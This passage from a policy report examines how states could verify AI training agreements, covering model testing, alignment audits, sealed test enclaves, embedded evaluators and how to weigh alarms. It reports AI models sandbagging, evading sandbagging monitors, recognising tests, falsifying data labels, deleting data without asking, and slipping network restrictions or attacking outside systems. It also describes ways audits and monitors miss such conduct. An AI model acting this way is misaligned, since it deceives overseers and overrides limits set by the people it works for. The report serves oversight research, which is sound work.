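A verifier could save work by reading only the changes from code it has already approved. If a developer changed 200 lines out of 200,000, reading them would take 40 minutes instead of four months. A change in w from 0.5 to 0.1 would also stand out, and the verifier could ask why it was made. CrossAudit has a similar safeguard, which refuses edits outside the part of the code under review and flags any tests that the author has removed. But the verifier may still accept a harmless-sounding reason, and a series of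 small approved changes can add up to a new method. Reading only the code changes would also miss new data fed into unchanged code.

The parties could instead require the developer to write simple code and document a reason for every setting, and let the verifier reject whatever it can't follow. Simpler code would probably slow training somewhat, because much of the complexity in real code comes from dividing the work efficiently among thousands of chips. Documentation can also be false. In another of Dong's experiments, an automatic check caught all 49 reports whose numbers disagreed with the underlying files, but none of the 25 whose numbers were wrong in the same way everywhere. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25. A verifier would therefore benefit from using both, but couldn't learn from either what a grader's weights reward.

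More AI reviewers would catch more faults and raise more false alarms. When Dong combined 20 readings from three groups of reviewers, they caught 48.2% of the faulty functions and flagged 36.0% of the correct ones, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 1.3. People would have to investigate all those alarms. Rival states would also have to agree on which models to trust as reviewers, or each let the other's model read its code.

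Publishing research openly would bring in far more readers, who can help correct errors. In the dispute over subliminal learning, Nief and colleagues made a claim about full fine-tuning, and within five months another group had shown where it fails. But a training run can finish in weeks, so a verifier who relied on the claim in the meantime might have approved a large run that passed on a hidden trait.

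Publishing a dangerous method also makes it available to anyone who wants to use it, and the two most detailed plans handle this risk in opposite ways. Plan A would require the team with the new grader to publish its work if it trained in an audited cluster, while MIRI's draft would prohibit publishing the grader if the division classed it as Banned.

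## Testing the finished model

A verifier who can't tell from the code what a reward will teach can test the model after training. The final weights reflect the combined effect of the data, the settings and the random seed, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how these interact. In the emergent misalignment experiments, for instance, the outcome for Llama-3.1-70B varied with the seed, but anyone could have measured the difference by questioning the finished models.

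The verifier also doesn't need a list of dangerous training methods, since a harmful effect may show up in the model's behaviour even if nobody has described the method that caused it. But the verifier can only ask a limited number of questions, and must be sure it is testing the right model.

### From the declared run to a test result

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three difficulties for a state that wants to evaluate another state's model. It has to make sure the model is the correct one, keep the process secure for both sides and use tests that work. A full procedure could run as follows:

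1. Before the run ends, the parties agree on the tests and on which results would break the rule.
2. The verifier checks the record of the declared run, for instance by recomputation, and notes the hash of the last checkpoint.
3. The verifier computes the hash of the weights loaded for the test. The two hashes must match exactly. Rounding differences don't matter at this step, because the test uses the recorded file and not a repeated run.
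4. A sealed computer runs the tests and reports the results in an agreed form.
5. The verifier compares the results with the rule.
6. Once the model is in use, the verifier keeps checking that the sites running it have the same weights, perhaps with proofs of which model produced an output.

MIRI points out that matching the weights could catch a developer who substitutes a weaker model for the test.

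In step 4, the developer doesn't want to reveal the weights, and the verifier doesn't want to reveal the questions, because a developer who knew them could train the model to answer only those questions well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Nvidia's chips already offer a version of this, but it may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

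How a model behaves depends on its instructions, its tools and the time it has to work on a problem, as well as on its weights, so the parties have to agree on which set-ups to test.

Step 5 is harder than it looks if the rule concerns behaviour. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), includes a test by the independent evaluator Apollo Research. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. A rule that allowed falsification in up to 1% of runs would permit Astra and forbid Sol. A rule that allowed none would forbid both, and perhaps every other large model if the verifier ran enough tests.

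### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, such as finding an unknown security flaw. Disposition tests measure what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it reports that it couldn't finish a task. In the rest of this section, a model "fails" a test if it shows a forbidden capability or behaviour and "passes" if it doesn't.

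If a model fails a capability test by finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, that is strong evidence that it can find such flaws. A pass could mean that the model lacks the ability, but also that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call "sandbagging". Apollo Research found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. The result of a capability test can therefore depend on the model's disposition. OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to underperform, can evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging.

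The likelihood ratio shows how much less a verifier learns from a pass than from a failure. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test fails 60% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the safe ones. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 30 (60 ÷ 2) and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 77%. A pass has a ratio of 0.41 (40 ÷ 98) and lowers that probability only to 4.3%.

A model can also pass because its harmful behaviour is rare. If it does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no example (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). A service that handles a million conversations a day would produce about 100 examples in that time. Testers can improve their odds by choosing situations likely to provoke the behaviour, but they need some idea of what to look for. Reading the training data can suggest what to try,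 as it would have with the educational version of GPT-4.1.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that measured evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

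Apollo had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra in six simulated environments, and could read the model's reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "xhigh", Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

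Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says more bluntly that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway (Rodriguez, 2026). Apollo's published conclusion is narrower because it concerns only what Apollo's own tests could show. OpenAI also had other evidence.

Part of that evidence came from a simulation of ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its programming assistant, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, with another AI model simulating the tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra's rate was far higher in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded every task in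 which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

That comparison is reassuring only if models write down their suspicions. Transformer (2026), a publication about AI, notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than measured. OpenAI also found that in one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor on its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little. A verifier who counts remarks about testing may see the count fall because a model writes down less of its reasoning, even if it recognises just as many tests.

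Suppose that half of the dangerous models that would have failed the hypothetical test above recognise it and behave well. The test then fails only 30% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 7.4%.

Evaluation awareness can also weaken the evidence from a failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 after the testers changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only what it correctly believes to be fake, the 60 runs are weaker evidence of what it would do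 in the real world. The institute was still studying this when OpenAI published the results. The institute added that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real incidents, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated provides little safety.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Most tests look for behaviour the testers thought of in advance. An alignment audit is a broader search for anything a model may be concealing. Researchers measure how well audits work with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a secret flaw and another group, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to find it.

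Marks and colleagues (2025) set up such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same game with AI agents as the auditors. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to examine its internal calculations. Anthropic found that access to the training data and the interpretability tools was key to winning. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. For comparison, four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of winning, would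 include at least one win 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar game.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which auditors had to find sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors could read test transcripts, question the models and examine their internal calculations. In the second, they could also train the models further.

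Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting files, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with these three versions and two harmless ones, and a researcher then had two hours to judge all five.

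Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI auditor on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They had trained all the models not to confess. The auditor could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any guess was right.

| Audit | Auditors and their access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three teams found the objective |
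| Anthropic | One AI agent with chat, training data and internal calculations | Found the same objective in 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Many such agents, with their findings pooled | 42% of attempts |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Human team with transcripts, prompts and internal calculations, 160 person-hours | Judged 1 of 5 models correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team, also allowed to train the models, 80 person-hours | Judged 2 of 5 models correctly |
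| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an automated auditor | Judged 5 of 5 models correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat only | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with the best additional tool | 58.0% of attempts |

The best result came from the game in which the models did not try to hide. Even there, the automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging across thousands of conversations obscured it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

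A treaty verifier's position is closer to that of the auditors who looked for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say their set-up represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, as the covert adversary in Shavit's model would. In the first phase, their auditors flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three harmless ones. Five models are too few for a reliable detection rate, but a verifier with this record would mostly accuse innocent developers.

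The AI auditor's success also depended on how the experimenters had trained each model. Averaged over all tools, it found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. All 56 models had a behaviour to find, so the experiment could not measure a false-alarm rate. A real verifier would also have to investigate up to nine wrong guesses for each right one. The models may have been easier to audit than models with naturally occurring flaws, because their flaws came from narrow fine-tuning, which tends to change a small part of a model in ways that researchers can interpret.

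Taylor and colleagues found a method that may help to enforce a rule on capability. Training on one correct example of a test question and its answer restored the full performance of all their sandbagging models. The method is less useful for detecting sandbagging, because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. But under a rule such as "no model that scores above 60% on test Y", the verifier can use the highest score it obtains by any agreed method, whatever made the score rise. The developer would have to let the verifier train a copy of the model inside the sealed computer and delete it afterwards. The method may also work less well on a model that sandbags to pursue its own goal, since the experimenters simply trained theirs to perform badly under certain conditions.

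### Hazards during the run

Even an accurate test of the finished model comes too late if the danger arises during training. On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run before there was a finished model to test, and then paused other training and tool use by its most capable models.

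This kind of hazard arises mainly in reinforcement learning. A model in pre-training only predicts existing text, but in reinforcement learning, developers who want to teach it practical work let it run programs and use other tools. Thousands of copies may act at once while their weights are still changing. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, objects that OpenAI ran 10,000 agents at once on a new model after only a few days of training, when nobody could have known whether the model was aligned.

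Since its agents broke into outside companies in July, OpenAI has tested some models earlier, requiring new models of Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them widely. This protects the company's own systems from a model that fails, but the evaluation still takes place after the model has been trained. The July break-in began during a cybersecurity evaluation, so the sealed setting for a test has to protect outsiders as well as the two parties' secrets.

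A finished model is also a hazard because it exists. Rodriguez notes that someone could steal it and that a capable enough model might try to escape. Both risks add to MIRI's case for banning large runs in advance.

### Tests at checkpoints

The verifier could test the model several times during the run, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and stop the run if a checkpoint comes too close to the limit. Because the model keeps improving between tests, the run has to stop below the limit. If scores on a capability test have been rising by 15 points between checkpoints and the rule forbids a score above 60, the verifier would have to stop the run at about 45. The verifier may need a wider margin because ability can rise suddenly and fine-tuning may add more later.

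An early checkpoint may be less likely than the finished model to recognise a test. In the experimental run that Apollo and OpenAI studied, evaluation awareness was ten times as high after training as before. OpenAI also found that Astra reasoned slightly more often about how it would be graded or monitored as training went on, although the size of the increase varied between datasets. But a bad disposition may not have developed by an early checkpoint. A checkpoint from pre-training may not even follow instructions, and the verifier would have to fine-tune a copy before holding a conversation with it.

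The main cost is idle hardware. Suppose a run on 100,000 chips would take 100 days without interruption, and the developer stops it nine times for tests of three days each, the same time Apollo had to test Astra. The run then takes 127 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the idle time costs about $130 million, on top of $480 million for the training. The developer could avoid most of this cost by continuing to train while the verifier tests a copy. But then the model might cross the limit during the three days before the result arrives, and any hazardous behaviour would continue during that time.

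More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly fails 2% of safe models and the errors are independent, nine tests will interrupt 17% of safe runs at least once (1 − 0.98⁹). Nine independent tests that each catch 30% of dangerous models would catch 96% of them, which might justify the interruptions. In practice, the verifier would probably use similar tests each time, and a model that recognised one would probably recognise the rest, so in the worst case all nine would catch the same 30%.

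An agent can also break out of its environment at any time between tests. Guarding against this requires secure isolation and continuous monitoring of the run. Seventeen days before the September incident, OpenAI reported that its monitoring covered all of Astra's tool use, including in training runs, and could page a person to stop them. This kind of monitor can cut an incident short, but only after the agent does something suspicious.

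## What a verifier may see, and who judges the result

OpenAI can watch all of Astra's tool use because it owns both the model and the machines. An outside verifier sees only what the prover or the law allows. The checks that reveal most about a run's safety, such as reading the data and testing the weights, also expose a developer's most valuable secrets. Arms inspectors had the same problem. The security publication War on the Rocks cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later war.

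An observation that both sides could accept as legitimate has to pass three tests:

- *It is authorised.* The prover has agreed to it, or a law that binds the prover allows it. Baker and colleagues call any other access a leak, even if the information never becomes public.
- *It reveals no more than the rule needs.* War on the Rocks calls this "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on.
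- *Both sides can trust the instrument.* The verifier must be confident that nobody has falsified the reading, and the prover must be confident that the device doesn't spy on it or sabotage its work.

A company's own activity log is authorised and may reveal very little, but a verifier has no reason to trust it. A stolen copy of the training data might convince the verifier completely, but it is unauthorised and contains far more than any rule requires.

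### Six channels of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of evidence into six "layers". They think a full version of any one layer could check a whole agreement on its own, but most of the technology needs years of work.

| Layer | What the verifier gets | What may leak | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code and data that a chip used | Models and code, if someone breaks the security | Whether someone has tampered with the chip |
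| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | The content of the traffic, unless sealed computers analyse it | Work that never crosses a tapped cable |
| Physical sensors, combined with recomputation | Readings such as power draw, and repeated samples of declared work | The timing and scale of the prover's work | Runs small enough to fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Anything a member of staff adds beyond the agreed subject | Violations by a small, loyal group |
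| Staff interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Secrets that slip out in an answer | Lies that the interviewers don't notice |
| National intelligence | Whatever the agencies can obtain | Potentially anything, since no agreement limits it | Whatever the target hides well |

The features inside the chips give the most complete view of the work, but they rely on the chip doing the work to report on it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. Flaws built into a chip usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

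Using several layers makes cheating harder. If three layers each had an independent 60% chance of exposing a violation, the violation would escape all three about 6% of the time (0.4³). The human layers also protect the technical ones, because anyone who wants to alter a chip design or tamper with a sensor needs accomplices, any of whom might report it.

### Sensors, glass and sealed rooms

Sensors outside the building reveal the least. A satellite can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission, and a power meter can show that a large training run is probably under way, but neither shows what the run is for.

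Even these readings can reveal secrets. War on the Rocks warns that a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and that patterns of outages could indicate how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could learn more by combining the reports with hiring records, publications and satellite images. The verifier can also store its readings, so the prover has to consider what a much better AI system might infer from them in ten years.

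The prover can limit this risk by letting less information leave the meter. A meter used to detect the rhythm of training takes at least two readings a second, or 172,800 a day. If it analysed the readings itself and reported only whether each five-minute recording had raised an alarm, it would send out 288 yes-or-no answers a day. The verifier then couldn't look for anything else in the data, which is what the prover wants.

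The tap-based design described earlier handles far more sensitive information but also lets little of it out. A simplified account calls it the "Glass Perimeter", because the two sides exchange data only as light. An optical splitter, which contains no electronics, copies the signal leaving the building. The verifier's computer receives one copy and calculates its hash. The operator checks this hash against its own before passing it on, so the verifier's computer can't hide anything else in the message.

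A verifier can still use the hashes to confirm a guess, because it can recognise the hash of any file it already has. The design is also better suited to inference than to training. A reply to a customer has a clear input and output, whereas training can run for a long time between checkpoints and involve every machine in the building. Repeating such a stretch might require the operator to hand over the whole data centre.

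Some checks need the weights themselves, so the parties would need a place to run them where neither can cheat the other. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing simple verification devices in ordinary data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Tests that involve secrets would run in the separate data centre.

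Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. Under these assumptions, they judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons.

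Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might guard such a site. The verifier supplies the computers and protects them from tampering. The prover controls the room that holds the computers, supervises the people who enter and limits what leaves. The prover may need to line the room with metal to block radio signals.

Limiting the output protects large secrets much better than small ones. Suppose the computers report a million pass-or-fail results a day, and someone has secretly programmed them to encode secrets in those results. Leaking the weights of an 810-gigabyte model would take about 17,700 years, but leaking a one-page, 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 35 minutes. The prover can reduce the risk by working out beforehand what the results should be and investigating any that differ, but only if it knows what the tests are.

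The narrow output also limits what the verifier can learn. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, a sealed computer that reported only the automated auditor's overall scores would have passed two saboteurs, even though the auditor had recorded clear evidence against both. The parties could let people or AI agents investigate inside the enclosure, but Baker and colleagues note that human investigators make it harder to keep secrets.

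Some of this already works on a small scale between parties that trust each other. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used protected chips to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot is weak evidence of how well such chips would protect one state from a determined attack by another.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator working inside the company can investigate unexpected results, which a fixed test can't do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so long before there was a final checkpoint for outsiders to test. Risk also depends on how a company supervises a model and responds to warnings, which outsiders can't learn from testing the weights.

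Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such access in a September 2026 essay that called on the industry to slow down. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, had started work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR employees have a desk, company equipment and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

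Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo's part involves six people for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of an employee who assesses risk | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
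| Limits on access | No customer data, protected legal exchanges or, by default, model architecture | Only what each agreed assessment needs |
| Can the company block a finding? | No, but it can remove passages in a few categories fixed in advance | It can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator publish what staff said? | Yes, subject to the same removals | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

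METR and Apollo can both tell the public when a company has withheld something. METR can say that the company removed too much, and Apollo can explain how a company's refusal to confirm a fact limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

METR has the highest level of access that Anthropic grants. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. At the lowest, the biosafety group SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish its results. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval.

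Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank can't refuse examiners, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Withholding the architecture would also hinder a verifier enforcing a compute limit, because the formula for a run's FLOP depends on it. Anthropic worries that METR's staff may also work for its competitors, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. The worry would be far greater if the evaluators worked for a rival government. Embedded evaluators therefore seem better suited to checks within one country or by a neutral body whose staff both sides have approved.

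### Publishing how models are trained

Plan A would make most of the secrets public instead of protecting them. Under its "total research transparency", almost anyone could read the same training code and results as a company's researchers, and run the same experiments. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, and so would customers' data.

One of METR's evaluators argued for this approach after leading an outside review of four AI companies. According to the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. The evaluators had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of misaligned models, so they couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have suggested what to ask next.

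The companies sent their answers through lawyers and press officers and decided which facts METR could publish. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material, and new considerations came up when more people saw it. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

Secrecy within METR can be tighter still. In an exercise at Anthropic in March, METR (2026) looked for weaknesses in how the company monitors AI agents. It gave Anthropic a 26-page report but shared only a redacted version with some METR staff. In METR's first embedded exercise, one employee worked alone and for three weeks couldn't tell his manager how it was going.

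Publishing everything would let outsiders look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Competitors' researchers would be especially useful because they have the expertise to recognise a violation and a reason to report it. The argument for publishing is strong when the question is whether a method is safe, since the answer may depend on a detail that no agreed test covers.

Publication, however, reveals more than a verifier needs to check compliance with the rule. The METR evaluator concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Publication also doesn't show that a company ran the code it published, so a verifier would still have to match the code to what the chips ran.

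### What staff can report

People can supply evidence that sensors don't record, including why a developer chose a particular run. Baker and colleagues suggest giving employees a confidential view of some of the claims their employer has made to the verifier. If the employer claimed that a cluster spent March on weather forecasts, a researcher who knows otherwise could then report the lie. The verifier would meet staff regularly in person, so that a government can't easily cut off contact, and could offer rewards or accept anonymous reports.

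Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one report is then 94% with 287 people and 18% with 20. A state can choose a small group. It can also watch the members closely and punish their families, which would lower both figures.

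If AI systems take over the research, even fewer people may know what a run is for. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Cheating would then require someone to remove that behaviour first, and that person could become a whistleblower.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can count as authorised if the parties agree on the subjects staff may discuss. Espionage can't, because the target hasn't agreed to it. States will spy anyway, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government that relies on spies may be unable to share its evidence without exposing them.

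### Powers that governments have now

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act lets it demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore ask about a model's risks and training, but the Act sets no limit on the size of a training run. Its powers also concern models offered in the EU, so it has little power over a foreign state's training run if the resulting model is not offered there.

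In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on the companies' cooperation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it "nonbinding". On 3 December, according to Reuters, the companies that signed it agreed on two dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls on its models. The controls are meant to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways.
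- By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

Each company hires its own auditor and sets its own internal standards. The auditor may find serious faults, and having one on site makes it easier to introduce stricter checks later. But a rival government would have little reason to accept the findings of an auditor the company chose and paid.

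### The surveillance objection

The tests of legitimacy protect the prover and the verifier, but customers' privacy is also at risk. A critic of Plan A objects that its taps would make it technically easy for governments to read almost anything people send to an AI system. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns all depend on AI, this could let governments oversee nearly everything they do.

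The plan includes privacy protections, under which data centres keep no record of some customers' conversations. The critic points out that these protections cover little computing. Up to 100,000 H100-equivalents could offer full protection and up to 100 million could offer partial protection, while up to 100 billion would offer none. If every category were full, about 0.1% of the computing would have any protection. Governments could also drop the protections later without affecting the rest of the deal.

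The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. American makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax already do much the same, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. He expects the rules to annoy the industry and raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. The rules wouldn't apply to phones and laptops, which contain nothing like an H100, a chip that costs about $40,000.

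This comparison works well for chip registration but is less reassuring about taps, because inspecting a medicine factory doesn't reveal what its customers are thinking. Pharmacies record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that any doctor in the state can read, which is closer to what the critic fears.

One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project replied to the critic that the plan would still work with much stronger privacy protections, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives. The author conceded that governments could adopt the plan and then remove the privacy rules, but said the same was true of other plans.

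The Glass Perimeter reduces the danger by letting only hashes and verdicts out of the building. But its equipment handles readable traffic inside, so customers have to trust governments not to replace it with something that keeps copies. The two governments could agree to do this together, and then neither would have a reason to expose the other. An independent body with access to the equipment would protect customers better than mutual suspicion between states.

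### Three inspections or seven

After the observations come in, someone has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements rather than technical calculations.

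A hypothetical calculation shows why both sides cared about the number of inspections. Suppose 20 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who pick three sites at random have a 60% chance of visiting at least one real test, while those who pick seven have a 92% chance. But seven inspections would also give foreign officials four more chances to look around. Whether 60% is enough depends on judgments outside seismology about how damaging the secret tests would be and how much the visits might reveal.

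The talks didn't produce a full ban. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive inspection. AI negotiators could fail in the same way by agreeing only on what they can easily observe, such as the number of chips, and leaving out the contents of training runs.

War on the Rocks adds that better instruments may not settle such disputes. An improved AI system can find more violations in the same data, but it can also infer more secrets, so the prover may offer less data. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more inspections.

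### What one alarm means

The accuracy of a test doesn't by itself show how likely a flagged site is to be guilty. Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 data centres and one is cheating. The test detects 87% of cheats and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On average it flags 0.87 guilty sites and 999 × 0.001, or about one, innocent site. The probability that a flagged site is guilty is therefore

0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.999) = 47%.

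An accusation based on this alarm alone would be wrong slightly more often than right, even though the test flags only one in a thousand innocent sites. The share of accusations that are wrong depends heavily on how common cheating is.

| Share of sites that cheat | Probability that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |

No instrument measures the share of sites that cheat, and rival governments will estimate it differently, so they can disagree about the verdict even when they accept the same readings and error rates. A government that expects one site in a hundred to cheat will put the probability of guilt at 90%. The accused government, which may sincerely believe that its sites almost never cheat, will put it at 8%.

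A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. In the original example, a second alarm from a test of the same quality raises the probability of guilt from 47% to 99.9%. But a guilty site would set off both tests only 76% of the time (0.87²), so a verifier that always waits for two alarms misses more cheats. Two programs that read the same faulty power meter would tend to make the same mistake, so the second alarm would add little.

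How sure a verifier needs to be depends on what it plans to do next. Let p be the probability of guilt, M the harm from letting a guilty site continue, and F the harm from acting against an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F.

At 47% suspicion, shutting the site down makes sense only if M is at least 1.15 times F. Asking for its records does little harm to an innocent operator, so F is small and even 8% suspicion may be enough to justify the request. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties. Each step lets the verifier gather evidence before taking one that would do more harm if the alarm were false.

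### Who has to prove what

The parties also have to decide what happens if the evidence remains unclear. A site with a 47% probability of cheating keeps running if the verifier must prove guilt, but if the operator must prove innocence, the site stops until the operator does. MIRI's rule puts the burden on operators by requiring them to switch off chips the agency can't verify.

A verifier can reasonably ask an operator for proof when an innocent operator could easily supply it. An honest company that kept good records of a flagged run can let the verifier repeat part of it. A state accused of hiding a data centre somewhere in its territory can't offer similar proof, because no record shows that a building doesn't exist. Refusing an inspection can count against a state, but an honest state may also refuse if the verifier asks for more than the agreement authorises. The parties would need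 to define the extent of each inspection before they treat a refusal as suspicious.

When safety tests are inconclusive, a government's choice of who bears the burden of proof may largely decide how the model is treated. Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, gave no substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Those tests wouldn't justify a release if the developer had to show that the model was safe, or justify stopping one if a regulator had to show that it was dangerous.

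### Disagreements about what is safe

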